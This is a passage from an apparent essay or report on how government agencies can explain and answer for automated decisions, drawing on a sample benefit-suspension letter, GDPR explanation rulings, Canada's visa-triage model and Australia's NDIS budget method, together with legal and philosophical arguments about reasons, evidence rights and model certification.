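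> We have paused your payments while we check your claim. A computer program chose your claim without any staff involvement, and we have not found anything wrong. The program used two facts: your monthly pay varied a lot between January and June (£400, £1,600, no figure for March, £400, £1,600, £1,000), and you changed address in May. We check every claim that the program scores at 60 or more, and yours scored 80. Each fact adds a few points, but having both adds many more, because the program learned this pattern from past claims that contained errors. You would have scored 20 with steady pay, or 30 if you had not moved. Please tell us what you earned in March, and whether anything else here is wrong. If your March pay was between £735 and £1,265, the program will treat your pay as steady. You can ask a member of staff to look at this decision again and consider your side.

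This letter probably meets the standard. In under 200 words, and without giving the formula, it identifies the data, explains how the program used them, and gives variations that would have changed the result. The most useful sentence is the one about March, which explains how the agency handled a gap in its records. If she earned £1,000 that month, her pay counts as steady, and a single payslip would reduce her score to 20. A letter that said only "irregular income and a recent change of address" would have been true, but it would not have told her that the payslip mattered.

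Meeting the standard becomes much harder if the model uses 400 features.

| What the court requires | With two facts | With 400 features |
|---|---|---|
| Which data the program used | Two facts and the entries behind them | A list too long to read, or a selection |
| How it used them | Two small effects and one joint effect | A summary that leaves out most interactions |
| Variations that would change the result (where appropriate) | Steady pay, no move, or a March payslip | A few true examples from a very large number |
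| Concise and intelligible | Yes | Only if the agency leaves a great deal out |

The agency could list the ten features with the largest SHAP shares, but the order may depend on the group it compares her with. It could give three true counterfactuals and still omit the field that contains a mistake. In a sensible letter, the agency would give some of each, state plainly that they are a selection, and offer her the full record. It is unknown whether a court would accept that as the principles "actually applied". The agency would avoid this risk if it used the scorecard from the running example.

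Even the short letter leaves out the model's error rates for different groups, which she might need for a legal challenge. In the previous section's invented audit, the model wrongly flagged people born abroad far more often than people born in the country. An explanation of her own score would not reveal this, and the court's press release does not mention error rates for groups. She would need the audit to argue that the selection was discriminatory.

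### What legal experts made of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed academics and practitioners who work on AI and law existing types of explanation for an automated decision on a credit application. These included SHAP values and contrastive explanations, which describe similar applicants who received a different result. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews.

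The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method satisfied the GDPR. The experts cared most about whether an explanation would help a person exercise their rights. They also raised the conflict of interest between the organisation providing an explanation and the person receiving it.

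This is a small study of one credit example with deliberately selected participants, so it cannot show how courts in general would react. Still, the participants had far more legal training than most claimants. If they struggled with a SHAP chart, an agency should not assume that attaching one to a letter fulfills its duty to give reasons.

### Whether technical explanations can satisfy the law

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law and concludes that current methods do not fully meet them. Its main concern is correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches what the model does. LIME and SHAP do not guarantee correctness, and there is no established way to choose between methods that disagree. The paper concentrates on disputes between private parties, but the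 objection is at least as serious for a public body that must defend its reasons in court.

On the more optimistic view, the law never required a complete account of the model. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as a way to help people without revealing the model's internal workings, and anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered record through it. The EU court has since accepted that variations in the data "could" be an appropriate part of an explanation, alongside a description of the procedure and principles. An agency that sent only a counterfactual would therefore be taking a considerable risk.

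Part of the disagreement comes from treating different questions as one. If a caseworker examined the evidence and reduced an award under a published rule, the legal reasons are the evidence and the rule, and no attribution method can improve on them. If payments stopped because of the score alone, the agency has to explain the score, and an approximation that might be wrong about this claimant is a weak basis for that explanation. The case for technical explanations is strongest when the agency can verify them against the model, as it can with a counterfactual or the exact points on a scorecard.

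Metikos and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, reviewed disputes before courts and data protection authorities across the EU and found many questions about the scope and content of the GDPR right and how to balance it against other interests. They expect the AI Act to raise similar questions. Until courts answer them, an agency can at least preserve the evidence. Fresz and colleagues suggest that the law may require an explanation that people can save and examine later. For a benefit decision, that means keeping the letter, the claimant's record and the exact version of the model together, because a model retrained before the appeal may give the claimant a different score for different reasons.

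## Who answers when no short list of drivers exists

A claimant can have the agency's letter, her own record and the exact version of the model, and still need a person who will answer for the result. In the running example, nobody chose this claimant, though everyone involved made real choices. A minister wanted fewer overpayments, the agency set the review threshold at 60, a supplier's developers trained the model, and a caseworker opened the file because the score was 80.

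### From the minister to the caseworker

| Who | What they decide | What they can say when asked about the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | The aim and the money available | The agency chose the method |
| Agency | Whether to use a model, the threshold, and what happens to flagged claims | The supplier built the model, and our staff make the decisions |
| Supplier | What to sell and how much to disclose | The agency chose the outcome and provided the records |
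| Developer | The features, the labels and the training method | Training set the weights |
| Caseworker | What to do with the file | The system selected it |

All five answers can be true at once. With a scorecard, the claimant can get past these answers by pointing to the line that adds 40 points for irregular income and asking who approved it. A model with 400 interacting features may have no such line, because nobody considered the combination of features that raised her score.

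Even if nobody wrote the model's rule, somebody approved the outcome it predicts, the records it learned from, the threshold and the tests it had to pass. The officials who decided to use the model have to answer for it and show what evidence they had when they decided. This makes the agency's senior officials the natural people to ask about the model. The caseworker can answer only for what she knew and had the power to change.

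### Canada's visa triage

Canada's federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), uses a model to sort applications from people abroad who want to visit the country. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's account of the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. It takes the government's account from an official impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body.

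The model sorts applications by complexity. It can also automatically approve a routine applicant's eligibility, after which an officer checks for other legal bars to entry. It cannot refuse anyone, and officers make the final decision on every application.

The model is a decision tree, so it is not a black box in the usual sense. The peer reviewers praised its transparency but recommended trying random forests, neural networks and other complex models. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. Someone on the modelling team could presumably trace why an application went into a particular tier.

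The officers who handle the applications could not explain how they were sorted, because IRCC does not tell them the sorting rules or show them the system's analysis. There is a good argument for this, since an officer who knew that the model had marked a file as complex might look for reasons to refuse it. But the officer who signs a refusal then cannot say how the file reached her or notice that the model misread it. IRCC could partly fix this problem by showing officers why the model sorted a file as it did after they have recorded their decisions.

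Applicants know even less. The impact assessment gives little detail about the features, the tiers or how sorting affects processing. Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer, and many of the supporting documents it mentions are not public. Das and colleagues conclude that these documents mainly serve auditors and other institutions.

One Reddit user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop, but the officer refused the visa. The refusal letter gave insufficient assets for the trip as the reason, but not the amount required. "Is this not enough?" the user asked. Other users answered such questions by guessing what would help, such as proof that you own property or have a job to return to. These guesses may help typical applicants, but they are less useful to people in unusual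 circumstances and may encourage some to misrepresent their situation.

Responsibility for delay is even harder to assign. One user saw the estimated processing time rise from around 210 days to over 390. The peer reviewers endorsed retraining the model every three months, so a 390-day wait could span four new versions. An applicant who asked why her file was not treated as routine would need an answer about the version that sorted it.

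IRCC rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". It reasoned that the model only sorts files and automates favourable findings. But applicants whose files are not routine benefit little when routine files move faster. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused visas wrote that she needed their help by November, and a later reversal of the refusal would have come after the baby was born.

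Only about 160 of the 3,227 Reddit posts (5%) were relevant, and people with problems are probably more likely to post. Applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm, and the study cannot establish that the algorithm caused any particular refusal or delay. Still, the study shows that an agency can choose a readable model and leave both the officer and the applicant unable to explain what happened.

### Australia's disability budgets

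Australia's dispute is mainly about who has the power to change a result. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 750,000 people. The agency that runs it, the NDIA, will move adults to a new planning process from April 2027, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's consultation paper *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026). An assessor will interview each person and record their needs in 12 areas of life. A set of rules called the budget method will turn the assessment into an amount of money, and an official called a delegate will approve the plan.

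Software currently helps draft plans, and staff can amend them. Lyons (2025) reports in *NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* that managers told staff in November 2025 that this would change. When a staff member asked who would decide the funding, a manager said only that it would not be the assessor. A director then explained that the delegate could accept the assessment or request another, but could not change the budget. The agency told Lyons that this was "not an automated system", because trained people would carry out the assessments.

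That reply is incomplete. Suppose the budget method converts a woman's assessment into 20 hours of help a week at $70 an hour, or $72,800 a year. The delegate agrees with her doctor that she needs 26 hours, which would cost $94,640. A new assessment may fix the problem if the assessor recorded something wrongly. But if the assessment is accurate and the method allows too little for people like her, another assessment will produce the same $72,800.

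An appeal might not help her either. The department's fact sheet, *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), confirms that participants can still go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. But the tribunal will check whether the delegate applied the rules correctly, and in this case the delegate did. Agency executives confirmed to senators that most participants would no longer be able to appeal the total amount of their funding to any outside body (Lyons, 2025, *Most NDIS participants will lose external avenue to appeal funding amounts*). In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 new cases against the agency to the tribunal, and the decision changed in 73% of them. People who appeal are not typical, but such a high rate of changed decisions weighs against narrowing the tribunal's powers.

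The people who could help her work at higher levels of government. The Commonwealth department drafts the rules with state and territory governments, and their disability ministers have to consider the drafts. A law passed in August 2026 also lets the federal minister set maximum prices on the agency's advice, according to the scheme's website (NDIS (2026)). A minister could truthfully say that he never saw her file, and the delegate that she never set the conversion rule. CathNews reported that an agency executive has also told senators that modelling showed the new system would save money, so it is especially important to know who chose a low figure and why.

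The budget method may not be a learned model. In the trade commentary *AI in the NDIS*, Barrett warns about an engine trained on past funding, but the consultation paper describes quotes, set funding levels and estimated hours of support. The government has promised to set out the calculations in the rules. If it does, the woman will be able to reproduce every step of her budget, but no official will have the authority to correct it.

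By August 2026 the department had not published the details, because it was still testing them. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected in March that it could not comment properly on a calculation it had not seen, and that the assessment tool had not been tested with autistic people. The tool is a modified version of an older one, and *NDIS rules* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), the department's reply to public comments, confirms that validation is still under way. The department nevertheless describes the new assessment as independently validated.

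Barrett proposes a useful test for claims that a human makes the decision. The person must have had enough information, authority and time to reach a different conclusion, and there must be a record that they considered one. Canadian visa officers have the authority to decide but lack information about how applications are sorted. Australian delegates will apparently see the assessment and the budget, but they have no authority to change the amount.

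### What people are owed

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people are owed reasons because they need them to look after their own interests. A benefit claimant cannot switch to another agency, so she needs to know the rules beforehand to plan, and afterwards to spot mistakes and hold officials to account. More accurate decisions do not remove this need. Even if the officer was right to refuse the transit visa, a traveller who is given no reason still does not know how much money to show next time.

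Software may not be able to supply those reasons. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to support a fair process including appeals, to respect people's agency, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that machine explanations are unsuited to the first three purposes but very good at the last. An official who knows she must write down her reasons may think more carefully, but a model's score is the same whether or not other software explains it later. An agency could therefore end up with explanations that make people accept decisions without improving them.

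This is a strong objection to attaching an automatic explanation to a finished score. It is weaker against a duty of explanation that an agency has to plan for, because that duty can influence which model the agency chooses. IRCC turned down more complex models partly for this reason.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics often demand more of machines than of people. We let a judge explain a decision by her beliefs and aims, without asking what happened in her brain, even though people are often wrong about why they acted and may construct their reasons afterwards. The paper argues that a similar level of explanation should be enough for a model. Rejecting a model that makes fewer mistakes than officials do, because it can't meet a standard no official meets, would harm the people affected by the extra mistakes.

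The usual reply is that an official can answer follow-up questions and face consequences. A lawyer can ask her whether she read the employer's letter, and a manager can retrain or dismiss her. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, adds that a model can repeat the same decision across thousands of cases and cannot testify about any of them. But a model is easier to test than a person because its scores are exact. It seems reasonable to require testimony from officials and repeatable tests of models. The usual reply, however, assumes that the official knows enough to answer and can act on what she learns. Questioning a Canadian officer about the sorting, or an Australian delegate about the conversion rule, would achieve little.

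### When a good record is enough

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) for relying on results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they were right to because they could see that it helped. Plausible theories about how treatments work have also misled doctors, so a good explanation is no substitute for a trial. On this view, an agency that insists on explanations may reject the tool that would help people most.

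In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), Eamon Duede argues more narrowly that scientists can use a network they do not understand to suggest an idea if they then confirm it by other means. Benefit reviews can work the same way, because the caseworker's findings can justify changing an award, though they do not justify the burden on everyone for whom the caseworker finds nothing.

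Hurricane forecasting provides an example of a good record. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported that a Google DeepMind model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in the season up to 6 September. Its errors were up to 30% smaller at five days. Everyone can compare a forecast with the storm's actual path within days, and evacuating a city doesn't change that path. A forecaster can reasonably rely on this record without a list of drivers.

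Public decisions rarely produce such clean evidence.

| Task | When the outcome becomes known | Cases with no known outcome | Can the decision change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane path | Within days | Very few | No |
| Benefit review | When the review ends | Claims nobody reviews | No, but it determines which errors come to light |
| Visitor visa | After the visit | Refused applicants | Yes, because a refused applicant cannot visit and leave on time |
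| Child welfare | After months or years | Harm nobody reports | Yes, because help may prevent harm and an investigation may lead to removal |

Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, reviews the 1,000 with the highest scores and finds 400 errors. If 1% of the other 9,000 claims contain errors, the review has found 400 of 490, or 82%. If 10% do, it has found 400 of 1,300, or 31%. The agency can't tell from its records which figure is right. Reviewing a random sample of the low-scoring claims would narrow the range, so fraud screening can come closer to the hurricane standard if the agency pays for those checks.

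Predictions in child welfare are harder to check because acting on them can change the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that 40 of 100 children will be seriously injured, social workers help all the families, and 10 children are injured. Either the model exaggerated the risk or the help prevented 30 injuries. Developers who retrain the model on these records may teach it that such families are safe. A model that predicts removal from home has the opposite problem. A high score may prompt an investigation that leads to removal, which then seems to confirm the prediction.

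Nobody could ethically withhold help from children in danger to find out which explanation is right. The Colorado trial described earlier avoided this problem by randomly varying whether staff saw the scores, then comparing what happened to the children. This tests whether using the tool helps children, the kind of evidence London relies on in medicine. It does not show that an individual score is correct, and a result from one county may not hold where staff have less time or experience.

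Nobody learns whether a refused visa applicant would have gone home on time. If developers judge a model by how well it matches officers' past decisions, a high accuracy score means only that it agrees with the officers, who may have been wrong. For the disability budgets, people disagree about what a correct amount would be, so nobody can show that a model is reliable until participants and officials accept the same standard.

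### Rights to evidence and records of the model

Stewart would give people a right to evidence before they go to court. A person told that her risk score was 0.73 cannot check the score, try other inputs or show that the score was wrong. Under his main proposal, she could submit altered versions of her record and see whether the result changed, without seeing the model's internals. The agency would need to keep the version of the model that scored her and run a secure testing service. In high-risk fields, a licensed representative would run the tests for her.

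Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had finished. People with at least some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 without it. Stewart says selection almost certainly explains part of the difference, and he does not claim that access causes success. The coding, which he did alone, may also exaggerate the difference, because he counted a claim specific enough to test as a sign of partial access, and strong cases tend to be specific.

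People also need a court or tribunal that can act on their evidence. In six of the cases, people had full access to the algorithm and still lost because US law shields online platforms from liability. The Australian woman could face a similar barrier if the tribunal could only order another assessment, even after she proved that the conversion rule was wrong.

The main objection to this right is that it leaves the work to the person with the least time and expertise. The right also covers only the model. A Canadian applicant could test whether having C$5,000 instead of C$1,500 would have put her in a different tier, but would not learn whether the officer would have approved her.

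In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) would place the burden on agencies instead. American courts review an agency's action using its administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons behind it. Caputo would add to that record a "Model and System Dossier" covering each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An agency would need a new legal process whenever a model update amounted to changing the rule. Courts would base their deference on whether the agency had audited its systems against set standards, rather than on its general expertise.

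This would answer the question about versions that Canada's visa system raises. It would also identify the officials who approved each change, if the dossier named them. But somebody would have to decide whether each retraining was significant, which for a system like Canada's would mean four decisions a year. Judges would also need enough technical help to tell a serious audit from a superficial one.

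The strongest objection to deferring to audits is that a model can pass one and still be wrong about the person in court. An audit may properly approve a model that is right 95% of the time, but the other 5% of cases still need a remedy. Audits could also add paperwork with little benefit, and Canada's impact assessment shows how much a completed form can leave out. Caputo recognizes that procedure can be burdensome, and describes an air-quality rule that took three years and a 200-page preamble to change one number. He expects deferring to audits to reduce the overall burden, because agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions. That is plausible for a stable model, but less so for one that changes every few months.

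### Certifying models or refusing them

Another approach combines expert certification with individual appeals. Independent experts would test a model before an agency used it, much as regulators test medicines. Someone with the power to change the result would hear appeals. The certifiers would need full access to the model, data from the affected population and the right to withdraw approval after a significant change. The appeal body would need the appellant's record, any new evidence and enough staff to consider both.

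This divides the work sensibly, because experts can judge error rates that no claimant could calculate, and claimants know facts about their lives that the experts do not. Australia currently seems to have neither part fully in place. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that the disability assessment tool may legally count as a medical device, but that nobody has asked the medicines and devices regulator to approve it. Approval would establish something about the tool's quality, but it would not restore the tribunal's power to change a budget.

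Certifiers need outcomes to test a model against. They could certify a hurricane model with confidence, but they might have to test a child welfare model against records shaped by earlier decisions. An official certificate could then make a poorly tested model harder to challenge. Appeals would catch some mistakes, but only for people who know something went wrong and have the energy to pursue it.

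An agency could also refuse to use any model it cannot explain. It would have to define "explain", for example by requiring that an official outside the development team be able to work out a score from the record and state the reasons correctly. It would also have to test readable alternatives and accept a paper process or a slower service if none was good enough. A major advantage is that officials can examine and approve the decision rule before it affects anyone.

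Refusing to use a better model harms the people it would have helped. If a complex model would identify 50 more children in serious danger each year than a readable one, and trials showed that staff used it well, refusing it would be hard to defend to those children. The argument for refusal is much stronger where the two perform about equally, as they often do on public-sector data. Even then, the agency has to tell its officials how the readable model works and let them correct its mistakes. Canada's visa officers work with a decision tree but still cannot tell an applicant why it sorted her file as it did.
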